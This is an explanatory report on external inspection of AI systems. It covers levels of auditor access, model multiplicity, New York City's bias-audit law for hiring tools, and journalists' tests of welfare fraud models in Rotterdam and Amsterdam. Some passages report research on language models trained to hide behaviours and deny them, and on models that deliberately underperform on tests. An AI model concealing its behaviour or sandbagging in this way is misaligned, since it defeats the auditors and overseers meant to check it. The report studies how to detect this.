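# External inspection of AI systems and access to their training data

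## What outsiders can be allowed to see in an AI system, and what each kind of access shows

External inspection of an AI system is any examination of it by people outside the company or agency that built or runs it. Inspectors may test what the system does, examine the model's internal workings or its training data, or question the people who made it. Much of this work is auditing, a systematic check against criteria fixed beforehand. Some of it is expert review, in which specialists rely on judgement as well as fixed tests and often see confidential material. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare auditing AI with the checks on American car makers, who answer to one federal agency for vehicle safety and to another for the fuel economy figures they publish. The reasons for wanting similar checks on AI are much the same. Regulators cannot enforce a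 rule without a way to check compliance, and customers cannot test the claims companies make about their products.

What inspectors can learn depends heavily on which parts of the system they are allowed to see, and understanding those parts requires knowing how developers build a model.

### How a model is made

Suppose a company wants software to score job applications. It gathers training data, which here means past applications and their outcomes. It also chooses an architecture, the form of the calculation that turns inputs, such as years of experience, into a score between 0 and 1. The architecture has many adjustable numbers, called weights. These start at more or less arbitrary values, so an untrained model's scores are meaningless.

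Training sets the final values of the model's weights. A program runs an application through the model, compares the score with the recorded outcome, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for every application, usually many times. The developers define the error by choosing the formula to minimise (the objective function). They also decide how long to train and which of several trained models to keep. A large language model is trained in essentially the same way, but it has billions of weights, its task is to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and further rounds of training teach it to hold a conversation.

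If a model follows a rule such as "prefer applicants with a degree", nobody wrote that rule down, and it is spread across the model's weights. A patient reader can still work out the rule from a short scoring formula. The developers of a large model can print every weight and still be unsure what it will do with an input unlike those it learned from. Anthropic, a leading developer of language models, publishes research on their inner workings in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which opens with the admission that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, likewise describes new capabilities and behaviours as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". An inspector who only asks the developers how their system will behave may therefore get an honest answer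 that turns out to be wrong.

### Three kinds of access

Black-box access lets inspectors only send a model inputs and see its outputs. Anyone who uses ChatGPT has it. White-box access lets them examine the model itself, including its weights and its internal activity as it processes an input. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also include permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, to see what behavior emerges. Many arrangements fall between the two and are usually called grey-box access. One of them lets inspectors see the probabilities the model assigned to answers it did not give.

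Cen and Alur liken black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. Neither shows an inspector much about how the system was made. Casper and colleagues therefore introduce outside-the-box access, which covers material about a system's development and use, including training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests. Its depth varies greatly, from a two-page description of a model to the full records of its training.

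Researchers don't always define these terms the same way. Cen and Alur count source code and the training procedure as white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class them as "outside-the-box" access. A company's statement that it gave auditors "white-box access" therefore doesn't make clear exactly what they saw.

Each kind of access supports a different sort of finding. Queries show how a system behaves, but only on the inputs somebody thought to try. The weights can show something of the mechanism behind that behaviour, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities a model does not normally display. Outside-the-box material, such as a description of the training procedure, shows the developer's choices. Cen and Alur recount that, around 2017, one of the objective functions behind Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists found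 that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, but the company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor reading the training procedure could have asked about the weighting much earlier, but could not have deduced from it alone what any particular user would see.

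A system's architecture without its weights shows more about how the system is laid out than about how it behaves. When the social media platform X published the architecture of its recommendation system, without the weights, outsiders learned that it drew half of a user's feed from accounts the user follows and half from elsewhere. They could compare this with the company's public statements, but they could not tell which posts the system would favour.

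### Who inspects

Cen and Alur sort auditors by their relation to the organisation under audit. Internal auditors work for it. External auditors are independent but work under a contract with it, and the contract usually settles what they will look at. Third-party auditors have no such contract: regulators, journalists and non-profit groups belong here, and so do academic researchers working on their own account. (Other writers use "third-party" for hired outsiders too.)

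Auditors with more access to an AI system tend to be less independent of the company that makes it. A hired auditor gets inside access but is paid by the company, and Casper and colleagues warn that companies can shop around for a lenient one. Journalists who investigate without permission are free of that pressure but usually see no more than an ordinary user does. A regulator can have both independence and access if a law lets it demand documents. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, treats independence as the main issue in deciding who should audit, and argues that a product team checking its own product should call the work "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than auditing.

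Auditing without permission has a respected precedent. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study in which they answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with White-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks on average than those with African-American-sounding names. The employers had not agreed to take part. Cen and Alur treat the study as a forerunner of black-box auditing, which it closely resembles because the researchers controlled the input and observed the output but could not see how employers made their decisions.

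According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide what access outsiders get to the most advanced AI systems, and outsiders can often only query the model through an interface.

### What training data leaves open

*Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, argues that reading the training data would not let an auditor establish that a system meets a given standard. The reason is model multiplicity, which means that the same training data can produce many models that behave differently.

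In a hypothetical example, two companies each train a hiring model on the same 1,000 applications, 800 from men and 200 from women. Each model gets 100 of them wrong.

| | Errors on 800 men | Errors on 200 women | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Model B | 40 (5%) | 60 (30%) | 100 (10%) |

Both companies can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. Model A is equally likely to misjudge women and men, while model B is six times as likely to misjudge a woman as a man. The difference could come from the objective function, since a procedure that minimises only total error doesn't account for how errors are distributed between groups. It could also come from a developer choosing one of several equally accurate candidates, or merely from different starting weights.

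An inspector who sees only the 1,000 applications will notice that men outnumber women four to one. But the same applications could have produced either the fair model or the unfair one, so the inspector can't tell from them which one the company built. The inspector could find out in an afternoon by running the model on the applications and counting its errors separately for men and women. Black-box access is enough for this, provided the inspector also has applications for which the right answer is known.

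The numbers are invented, but the effect is real. Models with the same dataset and accuracy score can make mistakes on different people, and *Cross-model Fairness* (2022) points out that the score may not reflect this difference. According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), equally accurate models for the same task often differ substantially in fairness. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that many predictions depend on the specific model developers chose and not purely on the data, so a rejected applicant may have been rejected because of a choice of model that nobody thought important.

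Multiplicity also makes it harder to audit a system from its outputs alone. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions for every case in the data, although gender influenced one model's decisions and the other relied on factors such as income and tax history. An auditor checking past decisions could not have told them apart. One who could submit invented applications might find the difference by changing only the applicant's gender, but would have to think of running that test.

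The data is still useful to an inspector. It shows whether a company took care to clean and balance its records, which matters in its own right, and it can point to problems worth testing for. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues add that a person contesting a decision could cite badly cleaned data as a ground for complaint.

### How much access is enough

Several obstacles keep inspectors from getting full access. Companies regard their models and training methods as trade secrets. Training data may contain personal records, or copyrighted works that the company cannot freely pass on. Anyone who stole a model's weights could copy or misuse the model. Inspection also takes money, computing power and people with scarce skills.

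Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how to weigh these drawbacks. Both papers, from 2024, are arguments about the access auditors should have, so neither is a guide to how auditing works today.

Cen and Alur propose black-box access as the minimum for every audit. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, whereas a query tests the model that will make the decisions. Queries also expose little of what companies want to protect. Auditors can use them to test a model before release, on situations that have not yet come up, and can reuse the same test on a new model even if its internals are completely different. This kind of testing works better on software than on people, because recruiters who know they are being observed can hide their preferences, and nobody can ask them to review ten thousand applications.

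Cen and Alur describe the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That seems too strong, because the claim holds if the company gives the auditor the same system it gives the public, and Cen and Alur list ensuring this among the problems still to be solved.

Beyond the minimum, they want the level of access to depend on the question the audit is meant to answer. An audit of unequal outcomes in hiring may need only queries and a suitable set of applicants. An inquiry into what the developers intended, which matters in much of American law, needs more, because a model's outputs contain no record of anyone's intentions. They propose to work out how much more by framing the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. They consider full access often unnecessary, partly because an audit that has to work across many systems cannot be tailored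 to each one.

Casper and colleagues think that auditors who can only query a system miss too much. A modern system accepts so many possible inputs that auditors can try only a small fraction of them, and must guess which ones matter. They will miss failures that appear only in response to an unusual trigger. They also cannot see how the system's parts work together, so they cannot tell whether the model declined a dangerous request or a separate filter caught it. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain itself does not help much, because its explanations tend not to match the process that produced the answer.

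Their best example is an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by shifting its answers to suit their politics. With queries, the auditor can collect conversations and look for signs of this, but finding none shows only that no sign turned up in those conversations. With white-box access, the auditor could check whether the model's internal activity reflects the user's politics at all. If nothing inside the model distinguishes a self-described conservative from a self-described liberal, that is much stronger evidence that it will not treat them differently.

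Casper and colleagues argue that concerns about secrecy can be managed, as they are in other fields. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses through a restricted interface. It can also bring auditors on site, as is done with nuclear inspectors, or bind them to confidentiality, as is done with financial auditors. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues suggest capping the number of queries even for black-box access, because with enough of them someone could in theory reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues also warn of a danger that Cen and Alur do not dwell on: an audit too shallow to find a system's faults can leave the public worse off than no audit, because people trust a system that has passed.

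The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say outright that black-box access is not sufficient in every context, and they agree that broader access allows deeper audits. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful, and add that even full access does not guarantee a good audit if the auditor is underfunded or compromised. Neither side thinks that training data alone can show how a system behaves. Diakopoulos reads the two together and takes queries as the baseline, with further access depending on the scope of the audit.

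Cen and Alur still disagree with Casper and colleagues about who must justify the level of access. Cen and Alur think an auditor who wants more than query access should show why the question requires it, whereas Casper and colleagues think anyone who wants a high level of scrutiny should grant a high level of access from the start. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the systems they had in mind. Cen and Alur work through a law on hiring tools, which take a limited set of facts and return a score, while Casper and colleagues worry mostly about large general-purpose models, which accept any text.

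In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small models to predict death or dependency after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies: a group of patients whose risk the model understated, a risk factor whose effect was reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. The auditor, an AI model called GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, could only invent patients and read the predictions for them. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

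That is a strong result for queries, on models of this size. But the instructions had named the three types of problem to look for, and the auditor raised many other alarms. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed, mostly because they described real but small quirks, and 15% described something not found in the model at all. Liu and Yang also tried giving the auditor the weights, which barely improved its description of the model. But they tried this only on two networks with no planted flaw, so the trial does not show whether weights help in finding one.

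In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task by training 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator with an ordinary chat interface identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, which used a second model to produce a wide variety of prompts, raised that to 58%. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity did worse. On average, they helped the investigator somewhat with one group of models and slightly hindered it with models trained more robustly against confessing. One of these tools altered internal activity in a way meant to make models more honest, but the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed false leads.

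This result reflects today's tools, used by one fairly small AI investigator, and better tools may get more out of the same weights, so it does not refute Casper and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to pick out models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Even the best method missed the hidden behaviour in about two runs out of five. Neither experiment gave the auditor any training data, code or internal documents, so neither tested the value of outside-the-box access.

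## New York City's hiring law: an audit based on outputs

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have those tools audited for bias every year. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. The auditor works mainly from records of who applied and whom the tool favoured.

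### What employers must do

The law covers tools that screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Before using one, an employer must make sure an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year, and must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice has to explain how to ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

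The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and sets its detailed rules. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bars anyone who helped make, sell or use a tool from auditing it, along with anyone who works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors, so employers choose their own. Most employers lease their tools from software vendors, but the employer alone must ensure that an audit takes place.

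The auditor must start with historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use on candidates. This is different from training data, which the vendor used to build the tool. Employers who use the same tool can pool their records, and an employer that has never used it can rely on other employers' records. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which can include invented applicants.

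DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) forbids auditors to infer anyone's race or sex from other details, for example with software. The calculation therefore leaves out applicants who did not state their race or sex, and the published summary gives only their number.

The rules do not require the auditor to see the training data, the code or the weights. According to Wright and colleagues, employers and their auditors typically have no direct access to the vendor's training data. An auditor with only historical data has less than black-box access, because the inputs come from real applicants and the auditor cannot choose them.

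### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each group. The selection rate is the share of the group's applicants that the tool selected. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median for all applicants.

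If a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 15 of 50 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. An employer with ten times as many applicants and the same rates would publish the same ratio.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller employer | 200 of 500 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| Larger employer | 2,000 of 5,000 (40%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.75 | 4.4 |

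Employment lawyers usually compare such ratios with 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a federal rule of thumb, a lower ratio is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool under that law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, and some of these groups are very small. In a sample table that DCWP provides, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors avoid reporting such unstable ratios by leaving out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still explain the omission and give the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate.

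### An audit as a hypothesis test

The last column of the table shows whether chance could plausibly explain the gap between men and women. The usual test starts by assuming that the tool has the same underlying selection rate for both. The smaller employer's tool selected 215 of 550 applicants overall, or 39.1%. If that were the true rate for everyone, the gap between the two groups would vary from one set of applicants to another with a standard error of

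√(0.391 × 0.609 × (1/500 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.072.

Dividing the smaller employer's observed gap of 0.10 by 0.072 gives a z of about 1.4. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. Statisticians conventionally call a difference significant when z is above 1.96, because chance would produce a difference that large only 5% of the time. For the larger employer, z is about 4.4, and chance would produce such a gap less than once in 50,000 times.

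So a ratio of 0.75 can be weak or very strong evidence, and the rules do not require the auditor to say which. The phrase "statistically significant" appears in them only as a test of whether there is enough historical data, and DCWP leaves the auditor to decide what it means.

Cen and Alur propose to treat the whole audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor first turns the legal requirement into a quantity, g, that is zero or less when the tool complies. If the law required an impact ratio of at least 0.8, for example, g could be 0.8 minus the tool's true ratio. The auditor then chooses which of two statements to presume:

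- The tool complies (g ≤ 0), unless the evidence is strong enough to reject this.
- The tool does not comply (g > 0), unless the evidence is strong enough to reject this.

The auditor also sets a tolerance, the acceptable risk of wrongly rejecting the starting statement, and states any assumptions about the applicants the tool will be used on. Cen and Alur compare the starting statement to a legal presumption and the evidence needed to overturn it to a burden of proof.

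If the auditor presumes compliance, the smaller employer is unlikely to be found noncompliant, because 50 women are too few to prove much. The larger employer might also be found compliant. Its records are strong evidence that the tool selects women less often than men, but weak evidence that the true ratio is below 0.8 (z is only about 0.9). Cen and Alur point out that this presumption rewards employers for handing over as little data as possible, and the rules set no minimum period for the records.

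Presuming that the tool does not comply gives the employer a reason to hand over more information, but it can be hard on small employers. Suppose the tool had selected 20 of the 50 women, exactly the men's rate. The employer would still fail to prove a ratio of at least 0.8, because z would be about 1.1 and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.64. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, z would be 3.5 and the tool would pass. Cen and Alur think the choice of presumption should depend on who ought to carry the burden of proof.

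They also find a flaw in the demand for a "statistically significant" audit. A significance test can reject its starting assumption but can never confirm it. If the auditor assumes that a tool is fair and it is, more data will not produce a significant result except by chance, so an auditor who took the demand literally could keep collecting data on applicants forever.

The framework also explains why Cen and Alur think queries may be enough for an audit like this one. The law concerns outcomes, and an auditor who knows the mix of applicants the tool will assess can estimate the rates from a sample.

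### What employers have published

Wright and colleagues studied what a job seeker could find out under the law. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs.

The search turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent by email.

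These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, some may have been waiting for an auditor, and others may have decided that the law did not cover their tool. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up inquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

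The published results were mostly favourable. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. They suspect that employers hold back the bad ones, and interviews with auditors for a companion study lend some support to this. The auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer might well make that choice on legal advice, since the city's fines for one continuing violation total at most $547,500 a year and a federal discrimination case could cost far more.

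A larger collection of audits showed less favorable results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This differs less from the earlier finding than it appears to, because a single audit can contain more than twenty ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count among the 53%.

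The quality of the audits is a bigger worry. Some auditors who used test data gave fake applicants random scores, so their audits did not measure how the tool treats anyone. When auditors pooled records from several employers, readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have if all the unidentified applicants belonged to it. Suppose 50 more people had applied to the smaller employer without giving their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 15 out of 100 if the tool rejected them all and 65 out of 100 if it selected them all. With the men's rate held at 40%, the impact ratio could range from 0.38 to 1.63.

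On this calculation, the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. Gerchick and colleagues admit that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a document that employers present as a check on bias.

### Which tools count

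Much of the trouble with compliance comes from the definition of a covered tool. Under DCWP's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. An employer that ranks applicants mainly by a tool's score must therefore commission an audit, while one that uses the same tool but says it gives the score and the recruiter's notes equal weight does not have to.

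ADP (2026), which sells recruitment software, publishes a Q&A about Profile Relevance, a tool that rates candidates. ADP begins its answer on whether Local Law 144 covers the tool by saying that it does not intend employers to rely solely on the tool. The law may still cover it, since a score can carry the most weight even when employers consider other factors.

An audit of outputs cannot resolve this, because the answer depends on how recruiters use the score. An inspector would have to read the employer's hiring procedures, question its recruiters and perhaps watch them work. Wright and colleagues would avoid the problem by covering any system that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result.

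### How the city has enforced the law

For the law's first two years, the city relied on complaints to enforce it, although applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them or that the tool needed an audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

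DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. This difference is more damning than the low number of published audits, because the documents were already public. The department had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped.

DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including written procedures and better handling of complaints. It also promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Those steps would give inspectors more to examine than the ratios, and might help them judge whether a tool falls under the law.

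In 2026 the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. His strategy for AI emphasises enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

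The law itself appears unchanged. In August 2026 the department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still described the original duties. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote in 2025, so a first case would be a real change. Wright and colleagues note that Local Law 144 itself gives DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. WilmerHale says the commissioner can issue subpoenas, though in a passage mainly about consumer protection. If that power extends to hiring tools, the department could find out which employers should have published an audit.

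### What the ratio leaves out

Even an honest audit with complete data would not show what caused its result. In the example above, the tool might mark down applicants with career breaks, or the men who applied might have had more of the experience the job requires. Either could produce a ratio of 0.75, but they call for different remedies. Cen and Alur accept that an audit of this kind may not show how to fix a problem, or whether the tool made a mistake about a particular person. The training data alone would not be enough to identify the cause either, since the same data can produce many different models. An auditor would have to examine the model as well, as journalists did with a welfare fraud system in Rotterdam.

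A good impact ratio can also miss a disparity among the top scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, all ten could be men. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the measure for this reason, since employers set their own cut-offs, which often differ.

The required ratios cover only race and sex, not age, disability or pregnancy. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit that met all of Local Law 144's requirements could have missed the problem.

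Some employers have responded by giving up the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported this before the city had enforced the law, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. This may or may not help applicants, because the recruiters who take over the screening could be more biased than the software, and the law does not require anyone to calculate an impact ratio for their decisions.

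## Rotterdam and Amsterdam: welfare fraud models opened to journalists

Journalists who examined a welfare fraud model in Rotterdam had access to the model, its training code and its training data, which is much more than New York's auditors usually get. They found clear bias. Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for a similar purpose and gave the same journalists access to it, but abandoned the project.

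Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model originally built by the consultancy Accenture to help decide whose benefits to re-examine. The model turned 315 facts about a person into a score between 0 and 1, and each year the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents, while others had investigators in their homes, reportedly sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes. Even small errors could lead to reduced benefits or a demand for a large repayment.

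### Two years of requests

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom working with the magazine WIRED, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. It contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam handed over a working model.

The material arrived in pieces over nearly two years, according to *Suspicion Machines Methodology* by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, who ran the tests. The city first released the training code, a list of the inputs and their relative importance, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. Getting the model file took about another year of negotiation. The city released the file when faced with possible court action, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED article that the Pulitzer Center helped fund.

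Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead, it sent a web page of charts showing how each input was distributed. When the reporters opened the page's source code, they found the real records behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said that "this should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data. They kept it under restricted access until publication, relying on exemptions for journalism in European privacy law.

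Feathers (2023) points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public got a full picture of the system only six years after Rotterdam began using it. The city had already stopped using it by then.

### Changing one trait at a time

Rotterdam's model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person's data and outputs a number, and the model combines the 500 numbers into a score. The reporters could run the model file on any records they chose. They counted a score as high-risk if it fell in the top 10% of scores for the training data, a cut-off they took from the city's code.

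They ran two tests for each input. The first scored the real records and asked whether the model flagged two groups equally often:

P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man).

A gap here might come from gender, or from something else that differs between women and men. The second test therefore held everything else fixed:

P(flagged | woman, other traits) = P(flagged | man, same other traits).

The reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to "man" and everyone in the other to "woman", and scored both.

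The two tests could give quite different results. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data. But when the reporters changed only the number of children, giving everyone one child, the model flagged just 1.09 times as many people as the 10% baseline. Most of the gap therefore came from traits associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Women's real scores averaged 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone produced nearly twice that difference, so other traits had been offsetting part of gender's effect.

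Language and age mattered more. About 20 inputs concerned language, and changing the ones that measured Dutch proficiency from strong to poor made people 2.22 times as likely to be rated high-risk. Age had the largest effect of any input. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

The reporters also turned a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam into "Sara", an invented single mother, by changing several traits in turn. People ranked above about 27,000 were at risk of investigation.

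| Change | Places moved | New rank out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical man | – | 16,815 |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

These ranks are estimates, because the reporters had to simulate the city's 30,000 scores from their average and spread. The size of each step also depends on the steps before it, because one changed answer can send a person down another branch of the tree. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes how Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old whom the city investigated twice without finding wrongdoing, entered her details into a reconstruction of the model. When she switched the gender from male to female, her score rose from a little over 0.4 to 0.51, far more than the average effect.

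Changing one trait can also create people who could not exist, such as a parent with no children. Braun and colleagues found more than 130 rules linking the inputs and changed linked inputs together. Some unlikely combinations remained, such as people over 60 with a young child. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones and mostly got similar results.

The journalists could not measure how well the scores predicted rule-breaking, because Rotterdam withheld the outcome of each person's investigation. The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than picking people at random. Random checks found a problem in about 21 cases out of 100, so a 50% improvement would mean about 32, and about two thirds of the people the model picked out would have broken no rule. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell gave a harsher assessment after looking at the city's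 performance graph, calling the model "essentially random guessing".

### What the records could not show

The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated. About half had broken a rule, a far higher share than in the random checks. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a sample proportionate to that age group's share of welfare recipients would have included about 880. The city had found its cases through random selection, anonymous tips and themed checks, such as checks on all the men in one postcode area, and it would not say how each person had been selected. If tips had mostly concerned women and random checks men, the model could have learned to associate women with rule-breaking even if both broke the rules equally often.

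The data also contained 54 fields based on caseworkers' judgement, including comments on people's appearance. One field for general comments recorded only whether the caseworker had written something (1) or not (0), so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

All this was good reason to distrust the model. But a model trained on only 52 young people could have scored the young too low or too high, so the reporters had to run it to learn that youth raised the score, and by how much. Similarly, the list of inputs showed that the city had recorded language skills, but the reporters had to run the model to measure the penalty for poor Dutch.

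By running the model, the reporters also found that age was the most important input in the version they tested, which the city had used in 2020 and 2021. But in its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, Rotterdam states that the algorithm did not process information such as age.

Neither the records nor the model could show whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often. Answering that required the missing outcomes, and even those would partly reflect whom investigators had chosen to check.

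### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019 to take over from caseworkers the first step of deciding which new welfare applications needed investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of faulty applications and avoid bias. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by MIT Technology Review with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes the project.

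Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose scoring is easier to understand and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved Smart Check, but in March 2022 a council that included welfare recipients asked the city to stop. The council argued that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

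When Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in January 2023, Amsterdam sent them at once. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' results, so the reporters wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that this was the first such arrangement it knew of. The totals included the kind of outcome data that Rotterdam had withheld. The reporters saw no sign of tampering, but they had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

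Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

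Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, while Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because a flag on one of them was more often a mistake. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

That choice had a drawback, because the second and third measures cannot both be equal across the two groups as long as the groups differ in the share of people who needed no investigation and the model wrongly flags anyone. The second measure equals the third multiplied by that share, which works out at about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. If the city had brought the second measure to 15% for both groups, the model would still have wrongly flagged 28% of blameless Dutch applicants (15/53) and about 37% of blameless non-Dutch ones (15/40). Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that reducing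 bias on one definition always increases it on another. That seems too strong, since a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, even if it could not close them all.

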